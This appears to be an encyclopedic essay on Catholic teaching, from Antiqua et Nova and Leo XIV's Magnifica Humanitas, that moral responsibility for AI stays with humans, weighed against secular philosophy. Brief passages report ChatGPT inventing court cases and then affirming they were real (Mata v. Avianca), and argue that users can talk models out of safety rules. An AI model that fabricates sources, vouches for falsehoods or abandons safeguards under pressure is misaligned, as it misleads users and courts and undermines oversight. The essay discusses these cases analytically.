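# Catholic teaching that moral responsibility for AI stays with humans

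## What the Vatican says about responsibility for AI

The Catholic Church teaches that people can be morally responsible for what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does, but the system itself cannot. It first stated this fully in *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 Vatican note on the relationship between artificial and human intelligence. Sixteen months later, Pope Leo XIV (2026) repeated the teaching with more authority and in more detail in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. The Church also demands that those who design, run or use AI answer for the decisions they make with its help.

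Most of the systems in question use machine learning. They find statistical patterns in large sets of past examples and apply them to new cases, such as loan applications or X-rays. Because programmers do not write the rules for these decisions, a system can reach results that its makers did not foresee and cannot fully explain. This is why responsibility for those results became a question.

### Two documents and their authority

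The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education wrote the 2025 note. A dicastery is roughly a ministry in the Roman Curia, the pope's central administration. Pope Francis approved the text on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication. The heads of the two offices dated it 28 January, the feast of Thomas Aquinas. They meant its 117 paragraphs mainly for people who hand on the faith, such as parents, teachers and bishops, but hoped others would read them too.

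Francis's approval matters because of a rule in *Donum Veritatis* (Vatican, 1990), an instruction on the work of theologians. When the pope expressly approves a document from the doctrinal office, it shares in his "ordinary magisterium", his everyday teaching authority. Encyclicals belong to the same category. In *What is a papal encyclical?*, Adibuah (2026) describes an encyclical as a pastoral letter from the pope, chiefly to bishops but also to Catholics and people in general, and adds that popes do not normally use encyclicals for solemn, infallible definitions. Catholics owe such non-definitive teaching what canon law calls a religious submission of intellect and will, which in practice means presuming that it is true.

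So the note and the encyclical differ in degree of authority. The Vatican tells theologians to judge a text's weight by the kind of document, how insistently Church authorities repeat the teaching, and how they word it. The teaching on responsibility gained weight by the first two criteria in May 2026, when a second pope repeated it in a more authoritative kind of document. The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, a commentary that shares the encyclical's title, calls this a leap and expects readers to treat the note as the encyclical's intellectual foundation. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) dates the signing to 15 May, 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, his encyclical on capital and labour. The new encyclical was published on 25 May.

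Not every statement in the two texts is equally firm. *Donum Veritatis* acknowledges that Church authorities sometimes address questions in which solid principles are mixed with "contingent and conjectural elements", and that the two may become distinguishable only with time. Leo XIV similarly warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date. The claim that a machine is not a moral agent is presumably a matter of principle, while guidance on how a bank or a ministry should organise its accountability looks much more contingent.

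### The 2025 note, paragraph by paragraph

In paragraph 39 of *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican makes its central claim that, between a machine and a human being, "only the latter is truly a moral agent", meaning someone who decides freely and accepts the consequences. It bases this claim on freedom and conscience, which it says machines lack, and on the fact that people design AI systems and decide what they are for.

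In paragraph 44, the two offices apply this to practice. Because "full moral causality" belongs only to personal agents, it is crucial to identify who is responsible for what an AI system does, especially when the system can learn. The word "full" allows that a machine is a cause in the ordinary sense, but not in the way that makes an agent praiseworthy or blameworthy. The offices acknowledge that identifying who is responsible is difficult, because people struggle to follow how deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of adjustable calculations, reach their answers, and because bad results may appear only after months or years. In response, they say that ultimate responsibility should rest with the human decision-makers and that there should be accountability at each stage of the process.

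*Antiqua et Nova* acknowledges in paragraph 45 that AI systems sometimes take paths no human can reconstruct, but says they still pursue goals that humans assigned. This is only a partial answer, because a person can set a goal without foreseeing how a system will pursue it, and the same paragraph warns that human control may shrink as models become better at learning on their own.

Paragraph 46 assigns responsibility to everyone who develops, produces, manages, oversees or uses AI. People who hand a task to a system and follow its results are, in the Vatican's words, "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". This is a strict standard for users, who often know least about the system, but the paragraph also says that algorithms should be trustworthy and transparent, and that regulation should keep "all legal entities" accountable for the use of AI and its consequences.

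Up to this point, responsibility has mostly meant answering for a result after the fact. In paragraph 47 the Vatican widens it with Francis's phrase "responsibility for the care for others", which he had described as more than accounting for results. On this wider reading, an official who follows every procedure but never asks how a decision affects the person subject to it has fallen short, even if no harm follows.

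The last relevant passage, paragraph 111, draws on the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who observed that people like to blame machines for personal and social troubles and judged it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine". Berdyaev was writing in the twentieth century about machinery in general, not learning systems in particular. His remark still brings out an implication of the earlier paragraphs, that if a machine cannot be responsible, nobody can really transfer responsibility to it. People can only act as though they had, and Berdyaev is criticizing that pretence.

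### What the encyclical adds

In paragraph 99, Leo XIV restates the claim about machines and puts more emphasis on their lack of experience. He writes that AI systems have no body, undergo no experiences, feel neither joy nor pain, have no moral conscience and do not "bear responsibility for consequences". A system may imitate the language of responsibility, he says, but it does not know from within what responsibility means.

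In paragraphs 102 to 105, the pope warns that decisions about jobs, credit, public services or a person's good name may pass entirely to automated systems without mercy or the hope that someone can change. He fears in paragraph 103 that an algorithm will in effect select who is worthy "without anyone bearing responsibility for that judgment". Political responsibility would then vanish too, and the people excluded would find it hard to object because the outcome looks neutral.

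He also denies that AI is morally neutral, because a tool embodies choices in what it measures, ignores and optimises. A system that treats some lives as less worthy is therefore wrong before anyone misuses it. He cites paragraph 41 of the note, which already contains this idea, but he states it more forcefully. On this view, a developer cannot blame all the harm on how a customer used the product.

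In paragraph 105, Leo XIV first asks that responsibility be clear at every stage, from the design of a system to reliance on it for concrete decisions. Because the inner workings of AI often remain opaque, he then calls for accountability, which he defines as the ability to identify who must account for a decision, justify it, monitor it, contest it when necessary and repair any harm. His footnote cites paragraphs 44 and 45 of the note, but neither mentions contesting a decision or repairing harm, the parts that matter most to the people affected. In the next paragraph he adds that abstract appeals to ethics are not enough, and asks for robust law and independent oversight.

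His call for clear responsibility is in some tension with what he writes a few pages earlier. In paragraph 98, he says that developers "cultivate" AI systems more than they build them, and that even the designers have only a limited understanding of how the systems work.

### Earlier statements

The Vatican had been working towards this position for some years. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) sets out six principles, including that those who design and deploy AI "must proceed with responsibility and transparency". It also proposes a "duty of explanation", under which people could learn the logic and purpose behind an algorithm's decisions, partly to make those decisions easier to trace. According to the Rome Call's *The call*, the first signatories on 28 February 2020 were the academy, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's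 innovation ministry.

The Rome Call does not have the standing of the later texts. The Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020) reports that three days before the signing, the academy's president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, called the Call a document of shared commitments and "not an official text of the Academy". Paglia also described the underlying problem more bluntly than the Call does. He said that human will and automatic calculation now combine in important decisions, which makes it harder to define who is responsible, and that in medicine human activity breaks up into pieces that no one can easily trace to an individual's will.

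In his address to the G7 leaders on 14 June 2024, Francis insisted that decisions must always stay with the human person, whatever technical choices a machine can make. He also admitted that the good use of advanced AI "will not be fully under the control" of its users or its programmers. The full address appears in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). The 2025 note quotes the address on human decisions in support of paragraph 44. Its warning about shrinking control in paragraph 45 makes a similar point to Francis's admission in different words.

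### Four terms and an invented case

Much of the argument depends on distinguishing four terms that people mix up in everyday speech. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can fairly praise or blame for its actions. Moral responsibility is the relation between such a being and an act or outcome that makes it fitting to praise the being, blame it or demand its reasons. Accountability is an arrangement under which an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, accept challenges to it and repair any harm it causes. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or undergo punishment, which may or may not depend on fault.

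People and organisations are often morally responsible, legally liable or accountable for something without being all three. A man who breaks a promise to a friend is morally responsible for it but usually owes nothing in law. A delivery firm may have to pay for a wall its driver knocked down, even though its managers did nothing wrong. A minister may have to explain a clerk's blunder to parliament even though she knew nothing about it at the time. Someone who is to blame may escape accountability because no one kept a record.

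A company is a legal entity, so paragraph 46 of the note makes it accountable, even though it is not a human being and has no conscience of its own. In the Vatican's usage, then, accountability applies to more than moral agents, so the lack of a conscience cannot be the whole reason for refusing to hold software accountable. Presumably the rest of the reason is that a company, unlike software, has people who can give an explanation and money to repair the harm.

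In a hypothetical case, a welfare office uses a learning system to flag benefit claims as possible fraud. A developer built the model, and a vendor sold it to the office and maintains it. The system keeps adjusting itself to new case data after delivery. The office director chose to buy it and set the staff's workload. A caseworker must approve each recommendation before it takes effect. She approves 300 a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without a break.

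One of the 300 concerns a shift worker whose hours and pay vary from week to week. The system treats this pattern as a sign of undeclared income, though he has declared everything. The caseworker clicks "approve", and the worker's benefit stops.

All four people involved are moral agents, but it is much less clear which of them is morally responsible for the mistake, since none of them intended it or knew of it. Whether anyone is accountable depends on whether the office has a named official who must explain the decision and can reverse it. The shift worker can then turn to that official even if nobody deserves blame. If he only gets a letter about an automated check, he has no one to turn to, however careless somebody may have been. Liability depends on the country's law, which might require the office to pay him the arrears without proof of fault.

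The note's two relevant paragraphs differ slightly on who is responsible in this case. Under paragraph 46, responsibility begins with the developer, the vendor and the director, and the caseworker shares in it. Paragraph 44 places ultimate responsibility on the human decision-makers, and the decision was formally the caseworker's. But it is questionable whether a person with 96 seconds and a recommendation on the screen is deciding anything.

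### Two claims

The Vatican teaches that machines cannot be responsible and that some human always is. These are separate claims, though they are easy to mistake for one.

Even if a machine cannot be responsible for harm, it does not follow that a person is. Lightning cannot be responsible for a burnt barn, but that does not make a farmer responsible. Similarly, when a machine does harm, it may be that no one meets the conditions for blame. Ruling this out requires a further premise, such as that for every harmful output, somebody could have foreseen and prevented it. Showing what machines lack cannot establish that premise, because it is about what people knew and controlled.

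In paragraph 39, the Vatican states as a fact that only the human is a moral agent, but both documents mostly treat human responsibility as something that could be lacking. Paragraph 44 says "it is important that" ultimate responsibility rest with human decision-makers. Leo XIV likewise asks that responsibility be clearly defined, and his warning about judgments for which no one bears responsibility would be pointless if such judgments could not occur. The main exception is the line about delegated power in paragraph 46, which states outright that users are responsible.

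The second claim can therefore be read as a description or as a demand. As a description, it means that some human is morally responsible whenever AI causes harm, and a single convincing counterexample would refute it. As a demand, it means that people must ensure that someone always answers for the harm, and a counterexample would only show that they had not yet done so. The shift worker's case could turn out to be such a counterexample. Establishing that the software is not to blame does not settle which of the developer, the vendor, the director and the caseworker is, if any.

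## Moral agency and the argument that machines lack it

The software in the shift worker's case drops off the list of suspects because, on the Catholic view, it is not a moral agent. The Vatican gives its reasons in paragraph 39 of *Antiqua et Nova*, in a few dense sentences with footnotes to the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its doctrine. In numbered steps, the argument is:

1. A moral agent makes its decisions freely.
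2. A moral agent accepts the consequences of its decisions.
3. A moral agent has a conscience that calls it to do good and avoid evil.
4. A moral agent is self-aware enough to follow its conscience, and uses prudence to find the good that is possible in each situation.
5. A machine does none of these things.
6. So a machine is not a moral agent.

The argument is valid, and its conclusion follows if machines fail any one of the four conditions. A critic has to show either that a machine could meet all four or that moral agency does not require all of them.

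In paragraphs 30 to 33, the two Vatican offices defend their view of machines by arguing that AI runs on data and computational logic, while human intelligence grows through sensation, emotion, relationships and a personal history. Much of this shows only that AI differs from a human mind, which isn't enough to establish that AI lacks moral agency.

### Freedom

Paragraph 1744 of the Vatican's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* defines freedom as "the power to act or not to act", which lets people act deliberately and makes their acts their own. Paragraph 1749 adds that freedom makes a human being a moral subject, "the father of his acts".

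Both passages owe much to Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian. In the *Summa Theologiae*, he writes that a stone falls without judging anything. A sheep sees a wolf and judges that it should run, but it judges from instinct and can reach only one conclusion. A human being reasons about what to do and can reach opposite conclusions about a particular act. In *De veritate*, his disputed questions on truth, Aquinas grants animals "a sort of conditional freedom", since they act or hold back according to their judgment. Humans have greater freedom because they can use reason to examine and revise their own judgments.

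The learning system in the welfare office behaves much like the sheep. It classifies an irregular pay record as suspicious and flags it without assessing whether irregular pay is a good sign of fraud.

Aquinas also considered behaviour that looks like reasoning. In an ancient story, a hunting dog comes to a three-way fork, sniffs two of the paths, finds no scent and runs down the third without sniffing, as if it had ruled out the other two. Aquinas attributed the dog's cleverness to God, who ordered its nature, just as a clock's cleverness belongs to the clockmaker. This fits the Vatican's emphasis on the people who design AI. But Aquinas supported his view by observing that all animals of one kind act alike, which does not carry over to learning systems, because two copies of the same system behave differently after training on different data.

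Language models, which generate text by predicting it piece by piece, are harder to classify than the fraud system because they can criticise and correct their own answers. Rufiner, Funes and colleagues, in *Non-Human Agents* (2025), describe such behaviour as resembling reasoning and even metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. They still conclude that assigning moral agency to AI is problematic, because it lacks consciousness, free will and moral understanding. Whether self-correction amounts to judging one's own judgment, in Aquinas's sense, depends on whether the system understands the criticism it produces, which the corrected text alone cannot show.

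Many secular philosophers would not accept that machines are unfree simply because their programs determine what they do. Compatibilists hold that a person can act freely even if earlier causes determined the act, so long as it came from the person's own reasons in the right way. Aquinas seems to require more. According to Jacob Andrews, Aquinas's account allows a general kind of responsibility without the ability to do otherwise, but requires that ability for moral responsibility. Randomness would not meet this requirement. Language models usually generate words partly by chance, so a model could have written something else, but only in the way that a lottery machine could have drawn a different number.

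### Conscience and prudence

The Catechism of the Catholic Church describes conscience as a law that God has written in the human heart, and as a sanctuary where a person is alone with God (paragraph 1776, quoting the Second Vatican Council). It also describes conscience as a judgment of reason by which people recognise the moral quality of an act they are about to perform, are performing or have performed (paragraph 1778).

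Paragraph 1780 divides the work of conscience into perceiving moral principles, applying them to the circumstances and judging the concrete act. A prudent person then chooses in line with that judgment. If the caseworker had more than 96 seconds, she might recall that it is wrong to take an honest man's income, notice that irregular pay proves nothing, and judge that she must not click "approve", in which case the prudent choice would be not to click it.

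A language model can write out every part of that reasoning, but on the Catholic account something would still be missing, because the caseworker's judgment is about her own act and she experiences it as binding. Paragraph 1779 says people should be sufficiently present to themselves to hear their conscience. A model that writes "I must not do this" may not be present to itself in this way, in which case the sentence would be correct but would not bind anyone.

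The strength of the argument depends on which description of conscience it uses. If conscience is God's voice in the heart, Catholics have strong grounds for denying it to machines, but an atheist has no reason to accept those grounds. If conscience is a judgment of reason, an atheist can agree that moral agents need one, and whether a machine could have one becomes partly a question about how machines work.

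### Accepting the consequences

Moral agency must require the ability to accept the consequences of one's actions rather than actual acceptance, since a driver who flees after an accident is still a moral agent. The Catechism says that a person's conscience can attest to a fault afterwards, and call to mind the forgiveness to ask for and the good still to do (paragraph 1781). Leo XIV writes in paragraph 128 of his encyclical that an algorithm's error is a flaw to correct, while a person's error can bring about profound change in that person.

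Engineers could retrain the fraud system so it never again flags a worker for irregular hours. This might protect claimants better than an official's remorse would. But nobody would have apologised to the shift worker, and the system would have no fault to acknowledge.

Both Vatican texts also stress that AI has no body. For Catholics, the lack of a body cannot by itself rule out moral agency, since the Church teaches that angels have intelligence and will but no bodies, and that some of them freely chose to sin. The body must matter because some creatures learn through it, from pain, affection and illness. Its absence is therefore indirect evidence about what a machine understands, rather than the failure of a fifth condition of moral agency.

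### Definitions that leave out conscience

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders (2004) define agency without requiring freedom or conscience. An agent must be interactive (it and its surroundings act on each other), autonomous (it can change its own state without an outside prompt) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. The fraud system arguably qualifies, since it adjusts itself to new cases and can cause people to lose their income.

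Floridi and Sanders separate responsibility, which requires intentions and other mental states, from accountability, by which they mean only being the source of a good or evil act. Accountability in this sense requires much less than having to explain a decision and repair the harm. Floridi and Sanders do not conclude that anyone should blame an accountable machine, but people can respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it.

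Much of Floridi and Sanders's disagreement with the Vatican is therefore about words. The Vatican defines a moral agent as a subject of moral responsibility, and Floridi and Sanders also deny that machines have such responsibility. Their vocabulary is useful for describing unintended harm as a moral evil rather than bad luck. But it could also help an office present a software update as a punishment, when the office has only repaired a tool and still owes the claimant an explanation.

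Christian List (2021) challenges the Vatican more directly in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. He points out that people already treat some non-human entities, such as companies, as agents that can bear responsibility. On this approach, moral agency depends on whether an entity faces morally significant choices, can form judgments about them and has enough control to act on those judgments. He tentatively concludes that AI systems could qualify under certain conditions. In high-stakes settings, he would allow autonomous systems only if engineers had made them function as moral agents or someone had agreed to accept liability.

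The comparison depends on companies being more than the sum of their members. Suppose a panel of three must decide whether a claimant committed fraud, which requires that he had undeclared income and that he understood the rules. Anna believes both. Ben believes the claimant had the income but misunderstood the rules. Carla believes the claimant understood the rules but had no undeclared income. If the panel votes on each point separately, both pass two to one and the panel finds fraud, although Ben and Carla each think there was none. The finding belongs to the panel and its procedure in a way that it does not belong to either of them.

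A defender of the Vatican can reply that the panel's members, Anna, Ben and Carla, each have a conscience, and any of them could object to the procedure or resign. The panel can respond to moral reasons because its members do, and software has no members. This seems to me the real weakness in the comparison, though anyone who makes this reply concedes that a group can be responsible without having a conscience of its own.

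In AI and Faith's *Human, Artificial, and Emergent Intelligence*, Mark Graves, a computer scientist and theologian, argues that the Vatican's picture of AI is out of date. He faults the 2025 note for treating AI as a tool "rather than an emergent phenomenon with evolving forms of agency". He argues that AI has a kind of body in its hardware and software, and that relationships with it may be different without being inauthentic. He also argues that not all humans live up to the note's account of humanity, since many have a troubled relationship with truth. He shares the Vatican's wish to stop people from shifting responsibility to machines, but thinks religious bodies should also help guide the moral development of AI.

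Graves's point about human failings does not refute the Vatican, which claims only that humans can seek truth and goodness, not that they reliably do. A liar is still a moral agent, which is why people blame him. Graves's argument that AI systems need moral guidance is more persuasive, but it does not show that they are moral agents, because systems that act without step-by-step instructions may need careful moral design either way.

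### Two secular arguments on the Vatican's side

The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) reaches the Vatican's conclusion without theology. In *Moral Zombies*, she adapts a thought experiment about zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but feel nothing. She argues that a being without feeling cannot value anything and therefore cannot act for moral reasons. In her view, a being must have experienced pain to understand what it means to hurt someone, and an algorithm's "values" would be at most items on a list with numbers attached.

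Véliz's argument that moral agency requires the capacity to feel resembles Leo XIV's remark that AI does not know "from within" what responsibility means. It explains why good behaviour might not be enough, since a zombie would behave perfectly while feeling nothing. The argument has two weak points. A person born unable to feel physical pain can still understand that torture is wrong, so the required experience must be broader than pain. A Catholic also cannot adopt the argument unchanged, because Aquinas held that angels have no bodily feelings yet can sin.

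Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, sets consciousness aside and argues from the design of current systems. Sarma holds that a genuine agent must be able to treat some boundaries as non-negotiable, whatever the reward for crossing them. It must also be able to stop when such a boundary is threatened, because continuing is impermissible rather than because stopping scores better. Sarma writes that when a plane's instruments contradict one another in a storm, the autopilot keeps optimising, while a human pilot suspends the process.

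Sarma then describes how developers commonly train language models. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text. People rank its answers, and a second model learns from these rankings to give each answer a single score. Further training pushes the first model towards answers that score highly. Because accuracy, politeness and safety all count towards the same score, any of them can be outweighed. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. On this view, a refusal is merely the output that scored best, which would explain why users can sometimes talk a model out of its safety rules.

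Sarma illustrates the point with *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a US case in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, it said yes. A human witness who gave that answer would have broken an obligation, but Sarma compares the system to a recording, which can be wrong without breaking one.

This argument does not prove, as Sarma claims it does, that no optimising system can be an agent. The score shapes a model during training, but the finished model does not normally use it to answer a question. Sarma makes a similar distinction for humans, saying that evolution selected them for reproductive fitness but produced minds that follow their own logic and do not calculate fitness. Sarma would have to explain why training could not likewise produce a network with boundaries it does not trade away.

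The evidence is also less decisive than Sarma suggests. Sarma accepts that outside observers can establish that a system lacks the required capacity but never that it has it, and infers that AI systems lack it because they flatter, invent facts and make up reasoning to fit a conclusion. People do all of these things too. Sarma replies that a person who fails to stop could have stopped, but this assumes the difference between people and machines that the failures were supposed to show.

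### What survives without theology

A well-known secular account of responsibility, *Responsibility and Control* (1998) by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, offers a better test of the Vatican's conditions. It holds that agents are responsible for an act only if it comes from a process that responds to reasons, including moral ones. Through this process, the agent must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern and be able to act on at least some of them. The process must also be the agent's own, which requires agents to see themselves as the source of what they do and as fair targets for praise and blame.

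Most of the Vatican's conditions survive in some form:

- **Freedom** survives as control, without the requirement that the agent could have done otherwise.
- **Prudence** survives as the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them.
- **Accepting consequences** becomes seeing oneself as answerable for one's conduct.
- **Conscience** survives as a judgment of reason, but not as a law that God has written in the heart.

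The fraud system fails this secular test. It can take account of the worker having declared everything only if its data include this in a usable form, and it has no view of itself. A modern language model is a harder case. Moral considerations do change its output, and it can write that it deserves blame. It is much less clear whether it sees itself that way or only produces sentences that a person with such a view would write. The secular argument therefore gives the Vatican's position strong support on narrow systems and weaker support on language models.

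### What models' moral answers show

If moral agency requires responsiveness to reasons, experiments on models' moral judgment are at least relevant. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 Americans to rate advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column. Participants rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

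The study measured how advice appeared to readers, who may reward fluency or a sympathetic tone. It did not require the model to act on its advice or bear the consequences of being wrong, so a book of wise letters might also score well.

In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but they also had a stronger preference for inaction. A second study, with 474 participants, confirmed this preference and found that most of the models, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no". Rewording a question so that "no" meant the opposite course of action could therefore reverse their advice. The models showed both biases again in a further study with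 491 participants and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

An adviser whose verdict depends on whether the question is "should I stay?" or "should I leave?" is responding to something other than the reasons for staying or leaving. On the secular test, this is stronger evidence against those models than high ratings are in their favour. But the researchers traced the biases mainly to the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, so the biases look like correctable faults, not permanent limits of machines. The models also date from 2024, and later ones may do better.

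Even if a model's moral answers were perfectly consistent, it would be unclear whether the model weighed the morally relevant facts or imitated similar discussions in its training data. Julia Haas and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, call this the facsimile problem in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by testing unfamiliar cases and changing one relevant detail at a time. Such tests could show that a model tracks moral reasons, but not that it has a conscience in the Catholic sense or feels anything.

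### Rejecting "artificial moral agents" while teaching machines values

In a passage on weapons in paragraph 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV discusses "artificial moral agents" and rejects the suggestion that machines might distinguish right from wrong more consistently than people. He writes that moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation, because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and "the recognition of the other as a person". For the same reason, he forbids entrusting lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems.

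His reply would hold even if machines judged well. Even a system that flagged fewer honest claimants than any caseworker would not recognise the shift worker as a person owed fair treatment. A critic could answer that the worker mainly wants his money, and that a more accurate system serves him better. That is a good argument for using the system, but it does not show that the system is responsible for its decisions.

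At the end of the same paragraph, the pope says that it remains important to instil "values and sound judgment" in AI as far as possible. This looks inconsistent with paragraph 99, where he writes that such systems do not judge good and evil. He is most likely using "judgment" in a derived sense, as people do when they call a law wise. The wisdom is the legislators', and the law extends it to cases they never saw. The purpose he gives is that well-designed systems should help people to hear their own consciences, and allow the models to set appropriate boundaries.

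In paragraph 111 he therefore asks developers to embed values in their work with transparency and with responsibility towards the communities it affects. In paragraph 107 he adds that "alignment", the effort to make AI act in line with human values, is not enough if a few companies decide which values count, so he wants open discussion of the ethical frameworks they use. He gives Graves much of the practical guidance Graves asked for, but still denies that AI is a moral agent.

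Some developers use language that sounds closer to Graves. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of the character it wants its Claude models to have. The company hopes that Claude will be a good, wise and virtuous agent and will use judgment in situations that no rule covers. It says it is deeply uncertain whether Claude has moral status, meaning whether anyone could wrong it. Whether Claude can itself do wrong is a separate question. A baby, for example, has moral status but is not yet a moral agent. Anthropic also describes itself as ultimately responsible for Claude, so its talk of virtue is not a claim that the model is responsible for its acts in the company's place.

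Christopher Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, said at the encyclical's Vatican launch that ambition, competition and financial pressure influence developers, and he asked for informed critics who would tell the laboratories when they are failing (USCCB, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, 2026). His request fits the pope's own call for outside scrutiny. The pressures he described also show a difficulty with instilling values in machines, since the people who do it have interests of their own.

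### Could a future machine be a moral agent?

In paragraph 32 of the 2025 note, the Vatican writes that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". The word "currently" seems to allow that it might do so later. Other passages suggest that it could not. Paragraph 31 attributes "inherent limitations" to AI, and the sentence about machines and moral agency in paragraph 39 is not limited to current technology.

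The passages are consistent if "replicate" means reproducing the results of discernment. On that reading, a future system might give moral advice as good as a wise person's and still not be a moral agent, just as Véliz's zombie would not be. Leo XIV's warning that statements about AI quickly become outdated would then apply to what he says about its abilities, and much less to his view of conscience.

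A further obstacle is the Catholic doctrine that God creates each human soul directly, which means engineers could not build one. The mathematician Alan Turing answered this objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that proposed his test of machine intelligence. He argued that parents do not make their children's souls either, and that builders of thinking machines might likewise only be providing "mansions for the souls" that God creates. His reply shows that the doctrine alone does not make an ensouled machine impossible, but it gives no reason to expect one.

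Secular arguments leave the question more open. Véliz's objection would not apply to a machine that could feel, and Sarma allows that a design not governed entirely by optimisation might qualify as a moral agent. But people would still have to recognise such a machine. Neither excellent moral advice nor a convincing apology would be enough evidence, since a system without feeling or conscience could produce both.

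## When Catholic moral theology holds a person responsible for an effect

Catholic theologians have long asked when people are responsible for something that went wrong. They call an act or effect "imputable" to people if others can rightly charge it to them as their own. The theologians had archers, helmsmen and drunkards in mind, but their conditions for imputability apply equally to the developer, vendor, director and caseworker in the welfare case.

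### Effects that people intend and effects that they allow

Under the Catechism of the Catholic Church, people are responsible for their acts to the extent that those acts are voluntary (paragraph 1734). They are responsible for whatever they directly will. They may also be responsible for something they did not want if it results from negligence about what they should have known or done, such as an accident caused by ignorance of traffic laws (paragraph 1736).

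Under paragraph 1737, a bad side effect is not imputable to a person who neither wanted it as an end nor used it as a means. Examples are a mother's exhaustion from nursing a sick child and a rescuer's death while helping someone in danger. To be imputable, a bad effect "must be foreseeable and the agent must have the possibility of avoiding it", as when a drunken driver kills someone.

Read literally, these rules are not fully consistent. The drunken driver did not want the death as an end or a means, so the first rule would clear him too. The mother could foresee and avoid her exhaustion, so the second rule alone would not clear her. The difference is that the mother had a good reason to accept the bad effect and the driver had none. In paragraph 2269, the Vatican applies this condition to killing. It teaches that unintentional killing is not morally imputable, but it does not excuse people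 who cause a death by acting without a proportionate reason. In *Christian Moral Principles*, reproduced on the website Catholic Bridge, the American theologian Germain Grisez writes that drunken drivers do not aim at harm but foresee that it may happen, and so bear some responsibility for it.

The same reasoning appears in a much older rule, the principle of double effect. It allows an act with a bad side effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the person neither wants the bad effect nor uses it as a means, and the reason for acting is serious enough. In *Jean-Pierre Gury's Sources*, Fleming (2022) examines the classic version by Gury, a nineteenth-century Jesuit. At first glance, Gury's sources suggest that the principle grew out of older rules for holding people responsible for indirect effects, though Fleming also finds two detours in that development.

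### Ignorance that excuses and ignorance that does not

Much of this teaching comes from Thomas Aquinas. In *Question 6. The voluntary and the involuntary* of the *Summa Theologiae*, he holds that an act is voluntary if it starts within the agent and the agent has some knowledge of its purpose. Failing to act can be voluntary too. If a helmsman stops steering and the ship sinks, he is responsible for the loss, but only because he "can and ought to act". If he was unable to steer, or nobody had given him the helm, he is not responsible, even if the ship sank because he was not there.

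Aquinas applies the same test to ignorance. People are still responsible if they avoid finding something out so that they will have an excuse, which he calls affected ignorance, or if they do not bother to learn what they ought to know. But an archer who takes proper precautions and still kills a passer-by he did not know was coming has killed involuntarily. Aquinas also considers a hunter who shoots his enemy, mistaking him for a stag, but would gladly have shot him anyway. The hunter did not will that killing, but his ignorance did not make him do anything he would have refused to do.

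The University of Notre Dame's *Treatise on Action*, a set of course notes on Aquinas, adds that the same action can be voluntary under one description and involuntary under another. The caseworker voluntarily approves a recommendation, but she does not voluntarily take an honest man's income, because she does not know that he is honest. Whether her ignorance excuses her depends on whether she could and should have known.

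### Harm that nobody could foresee

These rules make it hard to claim that some human is always responsible. Suppose the fraud system adjusts itself for months and then starts to flag people whose employers have changed their payroll software. The developer tested the system well, the vendor monitored it, and no reasonable check would have revealed the new pattern in time. Honest people lose their benefits, but because nobody could have foreseen this, the harm is not imputable to anyone under paragraph 1737.

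*The Start Button Problem* (2025) gives the example of a car factory that runs by itself once a person presses a button. If the robots adapt in a way that the person could not foresee or control, holding that person wholly responsible for the result may be too much. But the robots did not decide to adapt either, since they only executed a program that allowed adaptation from the start.

The Catechism teaches in paragraph 1793 that when people are not to blame for their ignorance, the evil they commit cannot be imputed to them, though it is still an evil. Church doctrine therefore allows for cases like those that secular philosophers call responsibility gaps, in which a machine causes harm and no one meets the usual conditions for being responsible. If "responsible" means that the harm can be imputed to a person, it cannot be true that some human is always responsible. Someone might still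 have a duty to repair the harm without having to answer for a fault.

*Dealing Responsibly with Responsibility*, a post on the forum of Catholic Theological Ethics in the World Church, observes that responsibility "is beginning to diffuse" as algorithms make more decisions. It insists that human actors must remain identifiable, but also predicts that theologians will have to think harder about the concept of responsibility itself.

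### Deploying a system that one knows is unpredictable

The best Catholic reply is that people can be negligent in using an unpredictable system at all, because they switch it on knowing that they don't know what it will do.

Aquinas discusses a parallel case in *Whether the consequences of the external action increase its goodness or malice*, another article of the *Summa*. Under the law of Exodus, a man who had been warned about his ox's habit of goring but did not shut it up faced death if it killed someone. He had not told the ox to gore anyone and could not have known whom it would attack, but Aquinas holds that the killing followed from the nature of the case and that the owner presumably foresaw it. Leo XIV believes that all AI developers know they do not fully understand their systems, and those who know this have been warned, as the ox's owner was.

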